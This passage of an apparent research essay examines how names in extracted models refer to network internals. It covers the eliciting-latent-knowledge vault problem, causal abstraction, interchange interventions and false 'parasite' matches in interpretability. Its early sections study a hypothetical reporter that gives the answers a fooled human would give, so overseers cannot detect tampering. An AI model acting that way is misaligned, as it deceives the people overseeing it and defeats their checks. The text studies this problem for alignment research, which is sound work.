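Suppose 100 plans lead to identical footage of the diamond, a thief takes the diamond in 10 of them, and a person who saw the footage would put the chance of theft at 10%. A direct translator answers "no" for those 10 plans, and a human simulator that gives the most likely answer says "yes" for all 100. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state to seed a random draw and answer "no" for about 10 plans. Its answers would vary as much as the direct translator's and would change with the predictor's state, but on average only one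 of its 10 "no" answers would correspond to a real theft. The proposal rewards a reporter for using information from inside the predictor, even if the reporter ignores what that information represents.

Other proposals needed more elaborate counterexamples:

| Proposal | Why it might favour a direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations | True answers carry useful information | The reporter encodes the information in its answers to questions that people can't check |
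| Penalise answers that jump when the predictor's state changes slightly | As a thief puts up the screen faster and faster, a human simulator's answer flips once the camera can't catch it | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change |
| Compress the predictor's state so that it answers questions but doesn't reveal the footage | A human simulator needs the footage | The most efficient compression may store what a person would conclude |
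| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then check that the other answers change plausibly | A direct translator's answers should follow the predictor's own causal structure | The reporter treats a small altered signal as a code for the change and simulates what people would expect to follow |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Translation may be easiest for a weak predictor and need only small updates afterwards | A stronger predictor may add a new way of predicting, for which it is cheaper to add a human simulator |

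These counterexamples are all hypothetical. The center rejects a method if it fails in any world its researchers can coherently describe, and the difficult worlds are mostly ones where simulating a person is much easier than translating. The counterexamples are therefore little evidence of how often ordinary training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that simple training on easy questions would produce a direct translator, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. But the manager of the app can't tell from matching answers alone whether that happened.

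### Whether any automatic method could be guaranteed to work

A more general argument starts by supposing that some automatic method succeeds. The method takes a predictor and a set of easy cases that people have labelled correctly, and produces a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Every "yes" is correct, so people can add the new cases to the easy set and run the method again, with a new predictor if necessary. Each run adds at least one case. If there is always a predictor whose computations help with the remaining cases, the process can stop only when every case has been answered correctly.

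But in some strange cases, people would have to decide whether their words still apply. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog's organs all look healthy, but it starves because it can't live on any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond is as good as the original. A reporter that stops applying "healthy" to the dog but still counts the diamond as "in the vault" must use some information about what people care about. The easy cases contained only answers to plain factual questions, so on this view no automatic method can offer both guarantees from a finite set of such cases. This is an informal argument, not a proof.

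One reply is that no reporter could guarantee a perfect record. If each run independently had a 99% chance of adding only correct cases, the chance of 100 runs without a mistake would be about 37%. People could train several reporters and accept only the cases they all agree on, but if the reporters were all human simulators, the same perfect screen would fool them all.

Another reply is that repetition can't create information. An ideal learner would extract everything the easy cases reveal in one step, so further runs could add only guesses. Proponents of the argument agree that it would be strange for repetition to work, which is why they doubt the method could exist. Critics answer that the strangeness comes from assuming a helpful predictor for every remaining case.

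For names, the most useful reply is that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could answer "ambiguous" if someone had taken the diamond apart and rebuilt it, and the system could keep to plans for which the answer is a clear "yes". Recognising ambiguous cases also takes some knowledge of what people care about, as the mirrored dog shows, but a reporter that labelled too many cases ambiguous could still be useful. The argument makes a guarantee over every conceivable case look unrealistic, but the perfect screen is a clear case, because everyone agrees that the diamond is gone. The name "user wellbeing" is harder to settle, because people disagree about wellbeing even in ordinary cases.

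### The reply from the Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues respond to this problem in their proposal for the Scientist AI. Users can ask it about a fact instead of a claim. The probabilities it gives to the latent facts behind an answer must be consistent with one another, because training penalises an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion.

Suppose the system assigns a 90% chance to tampering, an 80% chance to a thief taking the diamond after tampering, and no chance to anyone taking it otherwise. The chance that the diamond is in the vault must then be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. If the system gives 99% instead, its probabilities contradict one another and training can penalise it.

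But a reporter that always adopts the human's point of view can also be consistent. A person fooled by the footage might put the chance of tampering at 1%, which makes the chance that the diamond is in the vault 1 − 0.01 × 0.8 = 99.2%. These figures agree, so a consistency check can detect a reporter that mixes the two points of view, but not one that always adopts the human's.

A stronger defence is that the Scientist AI also has to explain its data. If the screen later rips, the record of the rip is evidence against the account in which nobody tampered. But in some of the worlds on the Alignment Research Center's list, nothing people do after the tampering will reveal it. The records then never give a reason to prefer the true account over the human's mistaken one, just as the app's data never distinguished wellbeing from reported wellbeing.

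Bengio and colleagues themselves have a reservation about beliefs that the network can't put into words. The 99.2% answer suggests a further difficulty, that the system could put a belief into words and still compute that belief's probability from a human's point of view. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to the Scientist AI. That seems hasty to me, because their theorems concern training on an evaluator's verdicts, while the Scientist AI is trained to match a posterior. The comparison holds best where the records consist mostly of human judgements about the fact in question.

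### Research in 2025 and 2026

Human judgements can settle what a name picks out under some conditions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers models with features that a linear function can translate into the human's. For such models, the ambiguity disappears if people correctly understand a varied enough set of cases.

The vault example shows how demanding this is. Let D be 1 if the diamond is there, C be 1 if the camera shows it and V be 1 if people can see signs of tampering. In the three cases that people can label, (D, C, V) is (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). D equals C − V in all of them, so more labels of these cases cannot distinguish a reporter that outputs D from one that outputs C − V. The two reporters give different outputs for a theft behind a perfect screen, which is (0, 1, 0), but people who see only the footage will mislabel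 it. Someone who staged the theft could label it correctly, and staging works for any trick that people can think of and carry out.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of oversight while training a language model, and giving the model a description of that quality. After deployment, users would ask for the answers that suit an ideal evaluator. This resembles a 2022 contest entry that trained a model on increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might learn only what the data look like at each level of care. Its behaviour for an ideal judge would then be unpredictable, because no such judge produced any of the data.

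No published method appears to handle all of the center's counterexamples. In 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog still treated the problem as an example of a hard-to-supervise task. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to the more basic question of how to estimate what a network will output by analysing its workings instead of running it on many samples. Its recent posts on this often cover small networks with random weights. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about resuming leadership of the center, Christiano describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of why networks behave as they do in training and use them to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious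 goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

Such explanations might eventually help determine what a name picks out. Christiano believes they could let researchers define training objectives by the causes of the regularities people observe. For the vault, this could mean rewarding a reporter for tracking whatever normally makes the diamond appear on camera. If a perfect screen produced the same image, the cause would be different. He says the center hasn't spent much time on this idea recently because finding the explanations is the main obstacle.

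## The view that a name refers when the internal quantity plays the right causal role

On a third view, an internal quantity deserves the name "user wellbeing" in an extracted causal model if it depends on what wellbeing depends on and affects what wellbeing affects. Similarly, a spreadsheet cell is a subtotal if it adds up the items above it and feeds into the tax and the total, even if someone labelled it "shipping".

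This view uses evidence that human judgements can't provide. A direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers in every case that people can label, but they compute those answers differently, and an engineer can look for the difference by intervening on the computation. Causal abstraction is the theory of what to look for.

### When a causal model abstracts a network

Causal abstraction compares two causal models. The low-level model is the network, with every activation as a variable. The high-level model is the extracted one, which has only a few named variables. For each named variable, an alignment map picks out a part of the network and gives a function that converts the activations there into a value of the variable. These parts can't overlap, but they don't have to cover the whole network (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, *Causal Abstraction*, 2023).

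The high-level model H abstracts the network L under the alignment map τ if

τ(L with intervention i, run on input x) = H with intervention τ(i), run on input τ(x)

for every input and every intervention that the map can translate. To get the left side, an engineer changes something in the network, runs it and translates the result into named variables. To get the right side, she translates the input and the change first, then runs the causal model. The results must agree.

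The interventions test whether the network reaches its outputs through the steps that the causal model shows, and not just whether the outputs match.

### Swapping one value for another

A post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a network that always adds three numbers correctly. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to the result. The causal model for this hypothesis has a variable S₁ for the first sum. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores S₁ in a hidden unit called L₃.

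She can check with an interchange intervention on two inputs. The base input is (1, 3, 5), for which S₁ is 4 and the output is 9. The source input is (4, 5, 6), for which S₁ is 9 and the output is 15. In the causal model, she replaces the base run's S₁ with the source's value, 9. The third number is still 5, so the output should be 9 + 5 = 14.

She then does the same in the network. She records the activation of L₃ on the source input, runs the network on the base input, overwrites L₃ with the recorded activation and lets the later layers finish. If the output is 14, she has some evidence that L₃ plays the role of S₁. Other outputs would suggest other names for L₃:

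| What L₃ supplies to the rest of the network | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Only the first number | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| Only the third number | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |
| Nothing | 9 |

A swap can distinguish between two candidate names only if they predict different outputs, so the choice of source matters. With (4, 3, 6) as the source, the output would be 12 whether L₃ supplied the first sum or only the first number, because the second number is 3 in both inputs.

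Swaps can also expose a value that the network stores but never uses. Geiger, Lu and colleagues give an example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), where a network adds three numbers using three hidden units. One unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another the sum of all three, and the last the third number, so for (1, 3, 5) they hold 4, 9 and 5. The output depends only on the unit that holds the sum of all three.

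A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, would read the first sum perfectly from the first of these units. But replacing that unit's value of 4 with the 9 it has for the input (4, 5, 6) leaves the output unchanged at 9, because nothing downstream uses the unit.

If the network and the causal model give the same output after every swap, the two variables are aligned. This rarely happens in large networks, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps where the outputs match. If each number in the addition example is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. A network can get all 1,000 sums right and still have a low interchange intervention accuracy, because it might not compute the first sum anywhere.

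### The 2021 study of quantified sentences

Geiger, Lu and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether language models contained particular steps of a known algorithm. Geiger and other co-authors had introduced the method the year before. The models had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

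The sentences came from templates, and an algorithm produced the correct labels. It compares matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases, and combines the results to work out the relation between the whole sentences. Its steps gave the researchers a ready-made causal model with named variables.

They trained two networks on the hardest version of the task, whose training set contains only the examples that a simple symbolic model would need to solve the test. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, scored 88.5% on the test. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 46.3% without pretraining.

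To find out whether BERT did better because it had learned the algorithm's steps, the researchers tested 13 variables one at a time, including the relation between the two sentences' object noun phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea". For each variable, they tried dozens of places in the network where it might be. At each place, they ran swaps for all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly.

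No variable passed every swap, so the researchers looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the output the causal model predicted. At least one swap in the group had to change the predicted output, so that a group couldn't pass just because none of its swaps made a difference.

For the object noun phrases, BERT's largest group contained 383 of the 1,000 examples, while the LSTM's contained 7. BERT's next best variable, which concerned negation, had a largest group of 214. No variable gave the LSTM a group larger than 25. Probes detected the noun-phrase relation at almost every location tested in BERT, but swaps worked well at only a few.

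This is good evidence that BERT had learned something like the named step and the LSTM hadn't, but weaker evidence that the name is exactly right. The claim covers only the 383 examples, which the researchers found by looking for examples whose swaps worked. They also tried rival variables that depended on one extra word, or on one or two fewer. All the rivals did worse, but the one that added the first sentence's subject noun reached 372, and a difference of 11 examples is weak evidence for choosing one name over the other.

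### Searching for the right alignment map

The 2021 method required researchers to guess where each variable was and to assume that different variables use different neurons. But a network can spread several quantities over the same neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with a network that has two inputs and two hidden neurons. The network should output "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the values of the two hidden neurons add up to more than 1.8.

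For the input (0, 1), the neurons have values −0.34 and 0.94, which add up to 0.60, so the output is "false". For (1, 1), the values are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the output is "true". The network also gets the other two inputs right.

Suppose a researcher takes the first neuron to stand for the first input. She runs the network on (0, 1) but replaces the first neuron's value with the one it has on (1, 1). Both inputs are now 1 in the causal model, so the model predicts "true". But the neurons' values add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

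The problem is her choice of map. If she first rotates the neurons' values back by 20 degrees, she gets the original inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. If h_base and h_source are a layer's activations on the two inputs, and R is a rotation, the method replaces h_base with

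h_new = R⁻¹(K·R·h_base + V·R·h_source)

V keeps the coordinates assigned to the named variable and sets the others to zero, while K does the reverse. The result therefore has the source's value for the variable and the base's values for everything else, and R⁻¹ turns it back into ordinary activations. The search then looks for the rotation that minimises

Σ Loss(network's output with h_new, causal model's output after the same swap)

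summed over pairs of base and source inputs. Gradient descent changes only R. The network and the causal model stay frozen, so the search can't improve the score by retraining the network to fit the names.

The researcher still has to choose a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes the second choice by learning the number of coordinates as well, and applies the method to the language model Alpaca. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the map more generally as any learnable, invertible function. A rotation is a simple case, and more complicated functions make a high score easier to get.

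Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a network trained to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match, as in (A, A, B, B), or if neither does, as in (A, B, C, D). It is "false" if only one pair matches, as in (A, B, C, C). The causal model has one variable per pair for whether that pair matches. The best rotation reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%, where chance was about 50%.

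As a check, the researchers ran the search on untrained networks, which perform the task at chance. It found nothing in small networks, but the score rose in networks with hidden layers far larger than the input. A rotation can therefore reveal accidental structure if there are enough neurons.

They also tested a BERT model on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The causal model had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". This variable also reached 100%.

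But the name "entails" was misleading. The researchers could split the part of the activations aligned with it into separate records of the two words, with an accuracy of 97% to 98%. At that point, the network had apparently stored "taxi" and "car" without yet computing how they were related. The same check on the object-matching network scored about 50%, so that network had computed whether the objects matched. Both names had passed the original test perfectly, and only a more detailed causal model showed that one was wrong.

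### From a role to a meaning

Even a perfect score shows only that part of a network behaves like a variable. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that this behavior can also give the part a meaning. They discuss a young child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike in the same way. Suppose she compares the shapes, compares the faces and then compares the two results. A causal model of her reasoning has a variable B₂, which is 1 if the faces have the same expression.

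Some state of the child's brain plays the role of B₂. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, that state means "those two faces have the same expression" because it depends on the two faces and affects her answer in the right ways. If a causal model abstracts a brain or a network, each part aligned with a variable inherits that variable's content. This is a form of functionalism, which identifies a mental state by what it does instead of what it is made of.

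They assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. The child's earlier perception has registered the faces, and her answer means "alike" or "not alike". They set aside how the inputs and outputs came to have these meanings. B₂ is about faces because its inputs are about faces. Without the assumption, the causal model would show only that B₂ is 1 when two inputs are equal, and the same model could describe a machine comparing coins or votes.

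How the child handles new cases determines how broad the name should be. B₂ may represent sameness in general if she can also compare arrows that point up or down, but otherwise it represents at most sameness within a limited range of things. The internal quantity in the app example has a limited range too, since it matches wellbeing far less often once the company offers its discount. If it deserves a name that includes "wellbeing" at all, the name should probably include the condition that nobody is paying the users for their answers.

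Mistakes are harder for this view to accommodate. Suppose the child's brain matches the causal model except for one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. We could say that B₂ has the wrong value for that pair. But we could also define a variable B₂* that is 1 for matching faces and for this pair, and then the brain would be right every time. B₂* is the better name if we judge only by how well it matches the causal behaviour.

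Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons we might still prefer B₂. The child may treat her answer as an error and correct it, which suggests that she aims at B₂ in her reasoning. The simpler variable may also better predict what she will do next. These reasons are convincing here because the exception is arbitrary.

The 50 mismatched users in the app example raise the same problem. For those users, the internal quantity is either a mistaken value of wellbeing or a correct value of reported wellbeing. Simplicity doesn't favour wellbeing this time, because "what the user ticked" is at least as simple as "how the user is doing".

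### A variable that nobody observes

In the addition example, the inputs determine the first sum, but a user's data don't determine their wellbeing. Two users can give the predictor identical data, with the same late nights and the same tick next to "fine", while one is happy and the other is miserable. A deterministic network must compute the same internal value for both, so no quantity inside it can equal wellbeing for every user. It can at most be an estimate.

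The contents of the inputs and outputs don't single out wellbeing either. The inputs are about when people use the app and what they tick, and the output is about whether they will stay. Either wellbeing or reported wellbeing could connect them. But the internal quantity always equals the check-in answer, an input that already has a content. On the most natural reading of the causal-role view, the quantity therefore inherits the content "reported wellbeing", and the label is wrong.

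The verdict would be less clear if the check-in were not an input. A predictor that read users' messages might compute something that agreed closely with both wellbeing and the report without copying either. To test the name with swaps, a researcher would need a value of wellbeing for each source user, because the causal model's predictions depend on it. She can work out a first sum herself, but someone has to tell her how a user is doing. If she takes the values from the check-in, a quantity that tracks the report will pass the test.

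Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes ways that causal-role theories could handle properties of the world, as opposed to properties of the text a network receives. One is to add a separate theory of reference, for instance that a state refers to whatever causes it in the right way. Another is to use what philosophers call a "long-armed" causal role, which extends beyond the network to include what produces its inputs and what its outputs affect. Harding also cites a proposal by Mollo and Millière that the network's task must involve the world.

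If the causal role extends to causes outside the predictor, it includes the user's wellbeing, but it still includes her report. Her wellbeing affects what she ticks, her tick affects the internal quantity, and the quantity affects the forecast. Both candidates for what the name refers to are therefore causes of the quantity, though wellbeing is the more distant one.

A thermometer hanging in direct sunlight raises a similar question. It correctly shows the temperature of its own bulb, yet we call the reading wrong because we hung the thermometer there to measure the air. Whether the reading refers to the nearer cause or the more distant one must therefore depend on something about purpose. For a trained network, the obvious candidate for that purpose is the task.

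### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding proposes three conditions under which a network's activations represent a property:

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | Train a probe to read the property off the activations |
| Use | The network uses that information to perform its task | Remove the information and see whether performance gets worse |
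| Misrepresentation | The activations could be wrong about the property | Correct the value where it seems wrong and see whether performance improves |

Harding draws the conditions from ideas that philosophers widely accept and describes them as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. The conditions are relative to a task the researcher specifies, so Harding can avoid the general question of how a network's states come to be about the world.

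Information is the easiest condition to meet. Harding measures it as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is the property and h is the activations. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. A probe that works well on new examples shows that the remaining uncertainty is small.

In the app example, suppose as before that 40 unwell users ticked "fine", and that the other 10 mismatched users were well but reported low wellbeing. Then 620 of the 1,000 users are doing well, and the uncertainty about a random user's wellbeing is 0.96 bits. Knowing the internal quantity reduces this to 0.28 bits, so the quantity carries 0.68 bits of information about wellbeing. It also carries all 0.93 bits about the report, so the information condition holds for both names.

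A researcher can test whether a model uses information about a property by removing that information and leaving everything else unchanged. Harding gives the example of a language model continuing "the man with the children". The model gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should make its prediction less certain, perhaps moving the probabilities to 50% each. If the model switches to "was", the edit has damaged something else, and the result isn't evidence that the model represents grammatical number.

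Researchers can't test the two names for the app's internal quantity separately this way, because the quantity is identical to the report. Any edit that removes its information about wellbeing also removes its information about the report. Harding suggests that when two properties are correlated in the training data and no edit can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by using only inputs on which the properties differ.

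In Harding's example of the misrepresentation test, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher thinks it does so because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. If she is right, changing the activations to represent the word as a noun, without changing anything else they represent, should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

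The 40 unwell users who ticked "fine" allow a similar experiment. The internal quantity is high for them, so the predictor gives each a 90% chance of staying. An engineer who knew how they were doing could set the quantity to low, which would change the forecast to 40%. The quantity would then match their wellbeing but not their report. Harding's strict version requires everything else to stay unchanged. This experiment doesn't meet that requirement, but it shows which of the two values serves the task better.

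Suppose only 40% of these users stay. When the engineer corrects the quantity, the average squared error of the forecasts for them falls from 0.49 to 0.24. By this test, the quantity represents wellbeing but is wrong about these 40 users. If 90% of them stay instead, the same correction raises the error from 0.09 to 0.34, and the test gives no reason to say that the quantity represents wellbeing.

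The network has the same weights, internal values and response to every swap in both cases. The cases differ in how 40 people behave after they close the app. The engineer also has to know that these people were unwell, but the check-in recorded them as fine.

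## The view that matching causal behaviour still leaves the name open

A successful swap is evidence for a variable's name only if a wrong name would probably have failed the same test. Sceptics about causal role doubt that it would, and their argument is much older than neural networks. Applied to networks, the argument is that the person who compares a causal model with a network also chooses the alignment map, and that almost any causal model will match if that choice is free enough.

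### Structure fits almost anything

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that physics reveals only the structure of the external world (how things are related), not what the things or relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman objected the next year that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. A claim only that some relation with a given structure holds among a group of things is true of any group with the right number of members, because we can always arrange the members in the required pattern and call the arrangement a relation.

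Suppose someone deletes the name "user wellbeing" from the app company's graph and claims only that some property belongs to 250 of the 500 late-night users and 400 of the other 500. There are about 10²⁵⁶ ways to choose such a set of users. Each set counts as a property in Newman's sense, even if its members have nothing in common except being on the same list. The claim has no substantial content unless the person making it specifies which property they mean, which the name was supposed to do.

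Around 1980 the philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the problem to whole theories. Given a complete list of true sentences about the users, we can pair each user with another and reinterpret the words. "User 212" now refers to her partner, User 213, and "ticked 'fine'" applies to anyone whose partner ticked "fine". The sentence "User 212 ticked 'fine'" is still true, because User 213's partner, User 212, did tick it. If we reinterpret every name and predicate this way, every sentence keeps its truth value, so even a complete list of true sentences can't determine what its words refer to.

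One reply is that causes fix reference, so "User 212" refers to the person whose account led us to use the name. Putnam answered that this only adds a sentence to the theory, and that we can reinterpret "causes" like any other word in it. Many philosophers think he misread the reply, which appeals to causation itself and not to a sentence about it. Intervening on a network still leaves open what "user wellbeing" refers to. An engineer who overwrites an activation seems to avoid Putnam's objection, because she changes the network instead of describing it. But the alignment map she chooses determines which change counts as setting "user wellbeing" to 1, and a different map would give the name a different interpretation.

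The argument also applies to the SmartVault reporter. Suppose we could guarantee that the reporter translates honestly, meaning it looks up each human word in a dictionary of the predictor's internal quantities and never alters a truth value. Training still determines the dictionary, and the only feedback is whether the answers match people's labels. If a perfect screen fools the people who write the labels, the best-scoring dictionary is one in which "the diamond is in the vault" stands for "the camera shows a diamond". The reporter would then be honest in this sense but give the same answers as a human simulator.

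In principle, training could construct a dictionary just to fit the labels. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation. A reporter could therefore predict what people will say and then search for an interpretation of the predictor that makes it true. Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee that a given network has enough parts for such an interpretation, and the dictionary might be enormous. Still, the larger the predictor is relative to the set of labels, the more dictionaries are likely to fit.

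### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Putnam and John Searle later made a similar argument about computation. If a program is just a sequence of states, and we may pair those states with the successive states of any physical object, then a rock runs every program. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation needs separate parts for separate variables, and that these parts must also respond correctly to changes that never happen. Causal abstraction requires both. According to Geiger and colleagues, a recent theorem yields a stronger version of the triviality argument that holds even when both requirements are met.

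The theorem comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They allow any alignment map that is invertible, so the map can't discard information, but they place no limit on its complexity. They then prove that any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves the task, under interchange interventions, if five assumptions hold:

| Assumption | How plausible it is |
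|---|---|
| Someone could list the possible inputs one by one | True of text and digital images |
| Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer | Approximately true in practice |
| In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output | Can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order | Likely for a large network and a reasonable algorithm |
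| The network solves the task | Usually true of networks that researchers try to interpret |

The second assumption means that one can always tell from the activations which input the network received. The third means that, whatever output the algorithm requires after a swap, some activations will produce it. An unrestricted map can therefore work roughly like a lookup table that covers every swap.

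One algorithm for adding three numbers adds the first two and then the third, while another adds the last two and then the first. Replacing the intermediate sum in a run on (1, 3, 5) with the one from (4, 5, 6) gives 9 + 5 = 14 under the first algorithm and 1 + 11 = 12 under the second. The same layer of the network that adds three numbers can pass both tests under different maps, so a researcher could call its contents "the sum of the first two numbers" or "the sum of the last two numbers" and get a perfect score either way.

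The theorem covers only variables that an algorithm can calculate from the inputs, so it doesn't cover the wellbeing of the app's user, which her data don't determine. It does cover any estimate of her wellbeing that an algorithm could calculate from the data, provided the rest of the algorithm still produces the right forecasts.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, starting with the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, the scores for the variables recording whether a pair matched fell sharply in the network's third layer, as if those variables had become hard to manipulate there. With non-linear maps, which were small invertible neural networks, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. So the finding about where the network stores these variables depended on the kind of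 map. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical input was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's inner variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, because those models can't do the task. The researchers scored the maps on sentences held out from training, so memorised answers don't explain the result. Much of the structure attributed to the models must have come from the maps.

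Training did affect how simple a map could be and still fit the network. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly from the start, but maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. We can therefore learn something about the network from the simplest map that works. But nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be. Researchers who study probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and never settled it.

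Not every attempt succeeded. One algorithm for the object task, which begins by copying the first object, scored around 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect their non-linear maps were too small. Geiger and colleagues take the failure as a sign of how contrived the maps in the theorem must be.

### An illusion in a three-unit network

Banning non-linear maps would block the general theorem, but a linear map can still pass the test without finding a variable that the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that returns its input. Given a number x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but changing it would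 change the output.

Swapping the third unit between two inputs changes the output as expected. Surprisingly, swapping along the diagonal between the first two units has the same effect. With 3 as the base input and 5 as the source, the base's hidden units hold (3, 0, 3). The source's first unit is higher by 2 and its second unit is the same, so a swap along the diagonal adds 1 to each and gives (4, 1, 3). The output is then 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, which is what the network outputs for input 5. The swap uses the difference in the first unit to change the output through the second, although the network never connects the two units.

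Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in a layer that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 46.7%, measured in log-odds, but swapping all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened it. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

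They also give an example that looks genuine. They found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which all the layers add their results, where swapping values reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after the same removal. So this check can separate some cases, at least when a researcher knows the network well enough to identify its disconnected directions.

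### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader class of false matches that don't require a disconnected direction. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". A copy of this model has one extra neuron, whose value is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original on every input.

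Swaps can appear to confirm even the absurd hypothesis that the gender of the subject determines the number of the verb. The activations can be described by two coordinates. The first is the gender neuron, which has no effect on anything, and the second is a direction that controls the verb, where negative values produce "is" and positive values produce "are". With illustrative numbers, "The man next to the counter" might be (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" (1, −0.5). A swap along the diagonal from the second sentence into the first adds 1 to both coordinates, which gives (0, 0.5), so the model now continues with "are". A researcher who looked only at swaps would wrongly conclude that gender controls the verb.

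Sutter and colleagues call the gender coordinate a discriminative direction, because it sorts inputs into two groups by some feature. The verb coordinate is a steering direction, because moving the activations along it changes the output predictably. An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a causally independent steering direction. They admit that causal independence is hard to define in a deep network, but suggest that either of two signs may indicate it. The two directions may concern unrelated features of the data, or moving along the first may not affect what the second does.

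Their main theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map will find a parasite. A swap of one variable under such a map has the form

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

The map reads the difference between the two inputs along the direction r and writes the result along the direction w. In a rotation r and w are the same, but a general linear map can read along the discriminative direction and write along the steering direction, with amplification. A swap between inputs of the same class must then leave the output alone, and a swap between classes must change it. Some amount of amplification achieves both if

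gap / spread > (max + threshold) / 2δ

Here δ is how far each class lies from zero along the discriminative direction, and spread is the largest difference within a class. Along the steering direction, the threshold is how far from zero the activations must be to determine the output, the gap is the smallest distance between any input's activations and that threshold, and max is the largest value any input produces.

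Suppose δ and the threshold are both 1, the spread is 0.1, the gap is 0.5 and the maximum is 3. The left side is then 5 and the right side is 2, so a parasite exists. With an amplification of 3, a swap within a class moves the activations by at most 0.3, which is less than the gap. A swap between classes moves them by more than 6, although 4 would be enough. The conditions concern only distances, so the network doesn't have to connect the two directions.

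A rotation can't amplify, so the corresponding theorem for rotations needs stricter conditions. One is that δ must exceed the maximum plus the threshold. In this example δ is 1 and that sum is 4, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a parasite. Restricting the maps to rotations makes parasites harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

### Parasites in real language models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations, applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates, and then swaps one of them.

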